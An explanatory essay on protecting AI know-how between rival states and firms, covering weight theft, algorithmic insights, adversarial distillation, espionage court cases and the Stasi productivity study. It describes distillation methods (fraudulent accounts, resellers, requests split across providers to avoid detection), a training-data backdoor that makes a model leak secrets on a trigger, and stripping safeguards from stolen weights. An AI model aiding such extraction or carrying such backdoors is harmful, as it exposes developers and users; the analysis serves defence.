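# Collective action problems in AI security between rival states and firms

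## What AI know-how can be stolen, and why is protecting it a shared problem?

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) own know-how that took years of work and billions of dollars to develop. Rival companies and foreign governments can gain a great deal by copying it, since copying is usually far cheaper than inventing. Economic espionage (taking trade secrets to benefit a foreign state or its firms) and the difficulty of defending against it are both much older than AI. A company that pays for security gets only part of the benefit, and the rest goes to its competitors, its government and the public.

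Three kinds of AI know-how are worth taking. The first is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The second is algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. The third is the skill a model shows in its answers, which a rival can copy by training another model to imitate those answers.

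### Model weights

A developer trains a model by repeatedly running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights to improve the output. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why the finished weights are such a good target for theft. Training takes data, techniques and a great deal of computing, and the report cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of this and needs only chips and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent for about every 750 words. The thief may be able to work out the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, from the weights themselves.

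Running a stolen model takes more hardware now than it did then. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, gives the example of Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has made public. Moonshot recommends running it on sixty-four or more linked AI chips. States and large firms have such equipment, but a small criminal group would probably have to rent it, and rental companies can check who their customers are.

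Weights leave a company mainly when hackers break in, through a software flaw or with a stolen password, or when an insider with access copies the file. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so moving a copy takes time and the company has a fair chance of noticing. Customers and most employees only need to send the model questions and read its answers, so a company can keep the weights on a few well-guarded servers and let only questions and answers through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though RAND had already counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked permanently.

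### Algorithmic insights

The second kind of know-how includes the basic design of a network, ways of cleaning training data, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended its earlier work on weights to these insights. According to the report, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a firm one year behind on methods would need roughly three times the computing to get the same result.

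Stolen weights give the thief one model, ready to use, while a stolen method can be used in every model the thief builds afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained that technique before its publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have made each of their own later language models much more usable. A method is worth little to a thief without chips, data and good engineers, so the only serious buyers are firms and states that already have an AI industry.

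Insights are much harder to contain than weights, mainly because they are found in so many places. RAND's 2024 scale for protecting weights runs from SL1 (stopping amateurs) to SL5 (plausibly stopping the most capable states). From SL2 up, it requires that weights stay on servers and off laptops, which prevents whole families of attack. No such rule can work for insights, because researchers use them all day, and they turn up in code, chat logs, slides, abandoned experiments and conversation.

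Many of the most valuable AI insights are very short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, someone could have explained the transformer attention mechanism, the design idea behind today's language models, over the phone or at a party. Spies can steal an insight that fits in a few sentences or a diagram using methods that could never transfer terabytes of data.

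The report lists 44 attack vectors, or ways in, under nine headings. Thirty-eight come from the earlier study of weights. Of the six new ones, five need no hacking at all:

- former employees who pass on what they know
- elicitation, in which an innocent-seeming conversation draws information out of someone
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden microphones and cameras inside it
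- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder

In the sixth, which is more unusual, an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets when it encounters a certain trigger. The twenty experts RAND consulted worried most about staff whom an adversary bribes, threatens, seduces or plants, and staff who talk too much. They also judged that even amateurs could use several of the routes, including former employees and badly configured systems.

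Hiring is a difficult case because it is normally legal and often good for everyone, yet researchers who change jobs take their memories with them. A court can order them to return files but cannot make them forget what they know. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, many do not even recognise that what they carry is a company secret. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, also writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them.

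The report defines five insight security levels to help companies decide how much protection they want. Each level is meant to protect against a particular class of attacker and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough means | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Monitoring software on key machines |
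| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing on a need-to-know basis; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Formal compartments; screening of new staff; no personal devices |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet; shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel |
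| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Security-cleared staff; no remote work; living quarters on site |

The measures all involve compartmentalisation, which means splitting knowledge up so that no single person or machine holds all of it. The first two levels are ordinary good practice and cost little. The top two would change what it is like to work at an AI company, and according to the report, firms probably could not manage all of the measures without government help. RAND's experts mostly agreed that strong protection is expensive and is necessary against strong attackers, but they disagreed about whether it is worth the price.

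Brundage suspects that for most insights it is not, and would focus on protecting weights. The last two rows of the table seem to support that view. A lab that stopped its researchers from travelling and housed them on site would lose many of them to a nearby competitor.

### Copying through a model's answers

The third route, adversarial distillation, requires no break-in. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, a standard technique that developers use on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It is adversarial when someone uses a rival's model without permission, usually against its terms of use.

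Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how distillation works in practice. The copier opens many accounts, often through resellers, and sends questions aimed at one valuable skill, such as writing software. It collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, and trains its own model on them. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and train on the grades. Each question looks like something an ordinary customer might ask, so the copier can be detected only from the pattern of thousands of near-identical requests arriving from hundreds of accounts. Resellers make that pattern harder to see. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the copier's requests with those of unrelated customers.

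Blocking a copier's accounts may not be enough, because the copier can also buy conversations that other people have had with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judged that this is much harder to stop. A company also cannot simply make its answers less informative, since its customers pay for informative answers.

How much a copier gains from distillation is less clear. In the months after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, Brundage wrote that he had seen no conclusive evidence that R1 was partly distilled from an OpenAI model. He added that even if it was, R1 still trailed OpenAI's best on various tests. A copier gets more by stealing the weights, which contain everything the original model learned, because a distilled model imitates only what its maker thought to ask about.

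### Who wants what

The leading firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. To stay ahead, they have to release products quickly and hire the best people, including each other's. Each therefore gains from some leaks and loses from others. In early 2025, Brundage put their leads at no more than a few months in the main area of competition, which leaves little room for security measures that slow research.

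Firms that are behind want to save time and money. In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using distillation to save both. Anthropic had accused three of the six in February 2026, and none of the three had publicly replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

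The government of a country that leads in AI wants to keep that lead and to keep dangerous capabilities away from its enemies. The government of a country that is behind wants to catch up, and its spies have resources no company can match. The American agencies allege that Beijing probably knew of the distillation campaigns. Martindale reported that China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

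For a state, the most valuable thing to steal may be a model that its developer has not yet released. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, predicts that China will try to sabotage such models as well as steal them. Banerjee's informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives the best reason to steal one: an unreleased model that speeds up AI research would help a country that is behind leap ahead.

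Criminals want money or a model that won't refuse harmful requests. A thief who has the weights can train away the safeguards that stop a model from helping with crimes such as cyberattacks. Reselling the weights looks less promising. Banerjee guesses that some states might pay over $100 million for a leading model, but doubts the figure because freely downloadable models may be only a couple of months behind.

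### Why the problem is shared

Economists and game theorists have terms for situations like this one, and four of them matter for what follows.

An *externality* is a harm or benefit that one person's decision causes for others. For example, someone who burns leaves in the garden saves a trip to the dump, but the smoke drifts over to the neighbours.

A *collective action problem* is a situation in which each party's sensible choice leaves the group worse off than cooperation would. For example, flatmates who share a kitchen all want it clean, but each would rather someone else did the washing-up, so the plates pile up.

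In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does best by defecting (choosing not to cooperate) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two shops in a town with a fixed number of customers can face this dilemma over advertising. If only one advertises, it wins customers from the other, so each is better off advertising whatever its rival decides. But if both advertise, they split the customers as before and have also paid for the advertisements.

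In an *assurance game*, each player wants to cooperate if and only if the other will. Two people who need to carry a sofa upstairs are in this position, because each is glad to lift if the other does but neither wants to lift alone.

The last two games need different solutions. The two people will carry the sofa upstairs once each has good reason to trust the other. Trust does not solve the shop owners' problem, because an owner who is certain that the rival will not advertise still gains by advertising. Something must change what the choices are worth to them, such as a penalty or the prospect of retaliation next month.

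AI security involves two decisions of this sort, made by different actors. The first is whether to steal, and mainly states and trailing firms make it. Each gains from its own thefts and loses from others' thefts, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma. But a country with little worth stealing loses less when everyone steals. Rival states also have no higher authority that could make them stop.

Leading firms mostly choose how well to defend themselves, and an externality weakens their incentive to do it well. A firm that tightens its security bears the whole burden of slower research and irritated staff, while much of the harm from weak security falls on others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that the theft of weights could wipe out years of a country's technological advantage and worsen the race between countries. Brundage adds that a break-in may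 never become public, in which case users and national security suffer while the company pays nothing. Even if a company is caught, it can lose only what it owns. An article in Lawfare notes that, for AI harms in general, victims bear any loss beyond what the firm can pay, so the firm has no financial reason to guard against that part of the loss.

How well one firm's defences work also depends on other firms' defences. Suppose three firms have worked out the same training method, but only two guard it well. A thief can steal it from the third, so the first two gain little from what they spent on security. Distillation adds to the problem. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, copiers deliberately split their requests among several providers so that no single company sees enough to recognise the campaign. The agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they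 see. Anthropic also says that "no company can solve this alone". It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument holds up for detecting distillation.

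## What has been taken from AI developers so far?

Most public knowledge of these losses comes from criminal trials, lawsuits and announcements by the companies that suffered them, so it leaves out thefts that companies never noticed or never disclosed. Most of the accusers are American, since American firms have the most to lose.

### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment put the number at more than 1,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Rongshu, a Chinese technology company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer while he still worked at Google. Prosecutors also said that in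 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, whose documents indicated plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. They said he moved the files to his own computer that December, shortly before he left Google.

The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train models, but included no models. They covered three things: Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia. The designs would presumably have interested Google's American competitors too.

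Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). They later expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not treated the material as secret. They told the jury that over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, that some documents had no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already made some of the information public (Poritz, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). If the lawyers were right about access, Google did not meet even the second of RAND's five levels for protecting insights, which calls for sharing on a need-to-know basis. In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts after deliberating for three hours (Bloomberg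 Law, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of all seven espionage counts. Unlike theft of trade secrets, economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding meant to give anyone in the government the secrets. According to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Ding had applied to a talent programme that the Chinese government sponsors, but the application was not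 enough to support the espionage counts.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding for the thefts to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today gives $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

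The court record supports the claim that Ding, a single employee, copied valuable know-how for a year and hoped to build a business on it. It does not support the frequent use of his case as an example of Chinese state espionage. The judge ruled on what prosecutors had proved beyond reasonable doubt, so Beijing may still have wanted the files, but the claim that the Chinese state was behind the theft needs better evidence than the prosecutors presented.

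### American firms against each other

The other insider cases involve rival American companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused Li of misappropriating trade secrets, committing fraud and breaking a confidentiality agreement. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that employees who left xAI to work there had taken confidential information, including source code for xAI's Grok chatbot.

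OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* answered that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the supposed secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and dismissed a revised version for good in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that Lin held xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that Li gave away secrets in a presentation during recruitment. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI has appealed. It argues in its brief that Lin misapplied the federal trade-secrets law and wrongly discounted supporting allegations from former xAI staff, according to MLex's *xAI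 asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

The court therefore never examined whether any xAI code ended up in OpenAI's systems. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that xAI would have had great trouble proving it. A stolen machine part can be found inside a rival's product, but nobody can tell which training method produced a model by looking at the billions of numbers that make it up. A firm may know that an employee took a file and never learn whether the theft did any harm.

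Apple's suit against OpenAI has gone better for the accuser. Apple sued in July 2026, seeking damages and an order to stop the alleged theft (Fortune, 2026). Its claims range from stolen laptops to moles inside the company, according to Forlini's *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (2026). In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

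OpenAI made a similar accusation in return, telling the court that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* adds that OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims.

### What the companies say about distillation

The evidence for the distillation cases comes mainly from the victims' accounts of activity on their own systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000, under 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

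All three targeted reasoning, programming or the use of software tools, which are among the skills that customers pay most for. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude for answers about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism that would get past a censor. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", using network addresses, other technical records and, in some cases, reports from partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot records to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. The timing fitted MiniMax's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model,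 nearly half of the traffic moved to it within a day. An ordinary reseller with thousands of unrelated customers would probably not have switched so quickly.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic described its records without publishing them. Anthropic also has reasons to stress the threat. The three firms compete with it, and it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for American controls on chip exports, which it has long supported. Still, the claims are specific, and falsely accusing identifiable researchers would be a large risk for a company.

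Other American developers made similar reports in the same month. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models and that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get its Gemini model to reveal its reasoning, but did not name a culprit.

The accused have given few detailed answers, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures. DeepSeek had already addressed the question for its reasoning model, R1, when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the model R1 was built on had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. Their denial of deliberate distillation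 applies only to R1 and does not cover the later traffic that Anthropic describes.

### The American agencies' advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than any company had, accusing six firms of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The six were Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three firms Anthropic had already named. The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

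The agencies allege only that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, not that it ordered or paid for them, and they do not attribute the campaigns to Chinese intelligence services.

The agencies are much bolder about how important distillation was, claiming that it is the core of the six companies' development strategy rather than a supplement. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Such a small share could still matter a great deal, because developers use small amounts of carefully chosen data late in training to teach skills like reasoning. Volume alone therefore can't settle how important distillation was. A comparison of models trained with and without the distilled data would help, but the agencies don't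 provide one.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data by distillation. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and the first R1 in January 2025. The table compares those dates with the public release dates of nine of the twelve American models.

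| Model the advisory lists as a source | Public release | Available before the first R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
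| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other three are a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in April 2025, and "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't exactly match the names of any OpenAI products. So at most three of the twelve could have helped to train the original R1, and at least three were not public until after the period when DeepSeek supposedly distilled them.

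Part of this has an innocent explanation. DeepSeek kept updating both models, with a new R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 through most of that year, so a Claude model from February could have contributed to the May R1. These updates don't explain the stated period, though. Perhaps the agencies meant late 2025 rather than mid-2025, or merged two lists. They are similarly imprecise about MiniMax. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a few weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. They may have meant a later version of M2.

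A different problem with Moonshot's list is that it includes gpt-oss-20b, which does not belong on a list of malicious extraction. OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to download, under a licence that lets people use it more or less as they like. Training on its answers requires no false accounts and breaks no terms of service.

The errors in the advisory do not clear the six companies, because they do not affect the evidence Anthropic published seven months earlier. But the agencies were careless about facts that anyone can look up, which gives readers less reason to trust them on matters that only the agencies can see. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place, but to set aside the claim that it is the core of Chinese AI development until better evidence appears.

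### Is distillation theft?

Anthropic and the agencies object only to distillation done without permission. American developers' terms generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Using false accounts to evade these rules would be a breach of contract and probably a deception, but it is harder to say whether it is also theft.

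American trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids taking such information by improper means, which include misrepresentation but expressly exclude reverse engineering. A distiller can argue that it bought a product and studied how it behaves, as carmakers do when they take apart a competitor's car. The developer can reply that the distiller gained access through misrepresentation, by using 24,000 false identities. Copyright helps the developer less, because the US Copyright Office does not register text that has no human author.

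Critics also object that American developers are in no position to complain. They trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in 2023, as Fortune notes in its report on the Apple case. OpenAI says such training is fair use. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

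The comparison is fair, and the usual replies only partly answer it. Developers say that a distilled model competes directly with the one it imitates, but newspapers say the same about chatbots that answer questions from their articles. Developers also say that distillers broke an agreement. Many websites had terms against scraping too, although a distiller has at least opened an account and accepted the terms, which a scraper often has not. The strongest difference is deception, which applies only where a copier used false accounts.

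However, the objection is about hypocrisy, and a hypocrite can still suffer a real loss. The objection matters more for any attempt at agreement, because two governments that wanted to stop stealing from each other would first have to agree on what counts as stealing, and their views on distillation start far apart. Washington treats it as an attack on national technology, while a Chinese developer can describe it as learning from a product that its maker sells to most of the world.

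### Have states stolen model weights?

As of December 2026, no public evidence confirms that any state has stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The best-known leak of weights, which did not involve spies, happened in early 2023. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

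How reassuring this is depends on how often such a theft would become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model. Continued silence should lower that estimate to about 8% if 80% of such thefts became public, but only to about 26% if 20% did. These figures are invented, but the true rate is probably closer to 20%. A competent spy agency tries to leave no trace, and it can run a stolen model in its own buildings, where no outsider will see it. A company that notices a theft may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and a government may do so to protect its sources.

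In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data had been stolen. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

The clearest example of state theft staying hidden comes from the United States. In March 2014 the New York Times and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA, now one of the three agencies behind the advisory on distillation, had broken into the servers of Huawei. Huawei then mainly made telecoms equipment and is now China's leading designer of AI chips. The NSA had read the company's emails and copied source code for some of its products. The operation had run for years and became public only because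 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked NSA documents.

American officials answered that they do not steal trade secrets to help American companies. The NSA's stated aims were to look for links between Huawei and the Chinese military and to spy on other countries through the equipment Huawei sold them. These aims do differ from stealing to build a rival product, but the difference probably matters less to the company that has lost its source code. An agency that can copy code for spying could also copy it for other purposes.

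MiniMax's use of false accounts to put 13 million questions to Claude is some evidence that Chinese firms lack the weights of the leading American models. If MiniMax had a copy of Claude, it could have asked that copy the same questions without risking discovery. This is little evidence about whether Chinese intelligence has the weights. A spy agency that had stolen them might well keep them from commercial developers, because every additional user would make the theft easier to discover.

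## How much does a thief gain from economic espionage?

The gains from economic espionage are hard to measure because spy agencies seldom reveal what they stole, and firms that profit from stolen know-how have every reason to claim they developed it themselves. The best measurement comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, and Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate how much the East German economy gained.

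### What the Stasi's informants were worth

The database holds 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with a date, a source and a few keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe the method in detail in an early draft under the same title. They matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to sixteen industrial sectors, which placed 151,627 items in at least one sector. About two thirds of those items concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

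For each sector they then worked out total factor productivity, which is how much output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, in both Germanys. They asked whether East Germany did better against the West after a sector had received a lot of stolen information. In simplified form, their equation for the period 1970 to 1989 is:

change in ln(W/E) = ρ × (S/Y) + η × (patent gap) − θ × ln(W/E) + sector effects + year effects + error

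W and E are West and East German productivity in a sector, S is the number of items received over three years, and Y is the sector's East German output. The left-hand side is the change over the following three years, so a negative ρ means that espionage narrowed the productivity gap. The patent gap is a proxy for each side's own research. Sector effects control for lasting differences between industries, and year effects control for shocks common to all of them.

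The draft estimated ρ at −0.049, which means that one standard deviation more information (about 1.4 extra items per million euros of output) narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany by about 7%. The published version's figure is similar, at 7.3%, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022).

This estimate could mislead if the Stasi sent its spies to industries where East Germany was about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson checked for this in two ways. They re-estimated the effect using only the information they would expect from informants already at work in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have placed in response to later events. They also looked at what happened after productive informants went silent, which they presume was often because of retirement or a lost job. Both checks gave larger effects than the main estimate.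 They then compared West Germany with eighteen other developed countries that never received the Stasi's information, and found no similar narrowing of the gap. The evidence for a real effect is good, though it comes from a small sample of sixteen sectors over two decades.

East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage, according to the published estimate. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity being about 15% higher with espionage (1 divided by 0.867). Earlier drafts of the paper gave smaller estimates. The June 2017 draft had the gap 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, equivalent to about 6% on the published measure. A later draft had it 9.5% larger, according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial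 espionage*, and ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020) cites 10.3% from a working paper. Because the estimate doubled between drafts that used the same archive, it is safer to treat the effect as roughly a tenth.

Espionage raised East German productivity by about a tenth, which did not transform the country. The 2017 draft put West German productivity in 1989 at about 2.9 times the East German level, so espionage lifted East Germany from about 30% of the western level to about 35%.

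The espionage was very cheap, however. The draft valued the gain at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks in 1988, while the foreign intelligence service's yearly operating budget was about 31 million East and West German marks combined. That budget leaves out whatever factories spent on using the information, but the return would still be good if the true cost were fifty times higher.

### Who can use stolen knowledge

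Most of what the informants sent was probably useless. The Stasi began grading incoming items in 1980 and rated only 2.8% of those it graded "very valuable". One such item had an estimated effect more than seventy times that of an average item. Oddly, items of low value also seemed to help, while those of middling value did not. The grades may have been unreliable, or the sample too small to distinguish the effects of five grades. The finding that a few items produced most of the benefit is more believable than any of the exact numbers.

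Gains were also much larger where East Germany was already close behind. The estimated effect was twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap as in the quarter with the largest, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Presumably, engineers can use a missing piece only if they already know most of the rest. This fits the Soviet Union's experience with stolen technology, which often led to dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

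In the fast-moving field of computers and electronics, espionage slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany but did not reverse it. West Germany was 4.8 times as productive as East Germany in this sector in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989, even though the Stasi collected more information about it than about anything else. The 2017 draft estimates that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage.

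The stolen information may also have weakened East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more of it later filed fewer patents. One standard deviation more information was associated with about 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output, which is half the East German average. Some of this drop reflects a saving, because East Germany didn't need to reinvent what its spies had brought home. The Stasi claimed to have saved about 75 million East German marks in research costs. But a country that copies for long enough may lose the ability to develop technology of its own.

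The historian Kristie Macrakis, quoted by Georgia Tech, welcomed the study but has long argued that East German industrial espionage ultimately failed. Her best example is a one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, formally asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the chip, and informants delivered both in 1988. According to OODA Loop, Macrakis thinks espionage reached its limit with this attempt at advanced computing. Meyersson says in the same report that espionage is a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

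The thief's gain can also be much smaller than the victim's loss. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examines 164 publicly known cases against American firms, about 80% of which benefited China. Victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years, while firms that thieves had targeted unsuccessfully had no such fall. American exports in the affected industries were 60% lower after ten years, but Chinese exports did not increase on net.

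The Chinese part of this result is the weaker one. Chinese exports rose even in industries where the theft had failed, which suggests that something other than theft was affecting them, and export figures exclude anything that Chinese firms sold at home. A 60% fall across a whole industry also seems too large to blame on thefts from a few firms. The more useful finding for AI is that victims' revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend little on research, since a stolen secret soon goes out of date where technology changes quickly.

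### Weights and insights

Stolen weights are valuable to a developer only until it could have built or downloaded an equally good model, so their value depends on how far behind the thief is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the best downloadable models from any country have been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The true gap may be larger, because *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two.

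All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this lag from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is the time that stolen weights would save. Nobody can measure that time in advance. If the two periods are similar, stealing a released model would save a Chinese developer perhaps four months to a year. The gain would be larger for an unreleased model that could speed up AI research.

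A thief who has the necessary hardware and also steals the software to run the weights can use them almost immediately. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one participant guessed that rebuilding missing software could take anywhere from many months to millions of years of one person's work, depending on how unusual the design was. The upper end seems implausible, and a thief who can reach the weights can probably reach the code. Weights reveal little about how their owner trained them, though Banerjee points out that questioning a model trained on a company's internal documents might reveal some of the company's secrets.

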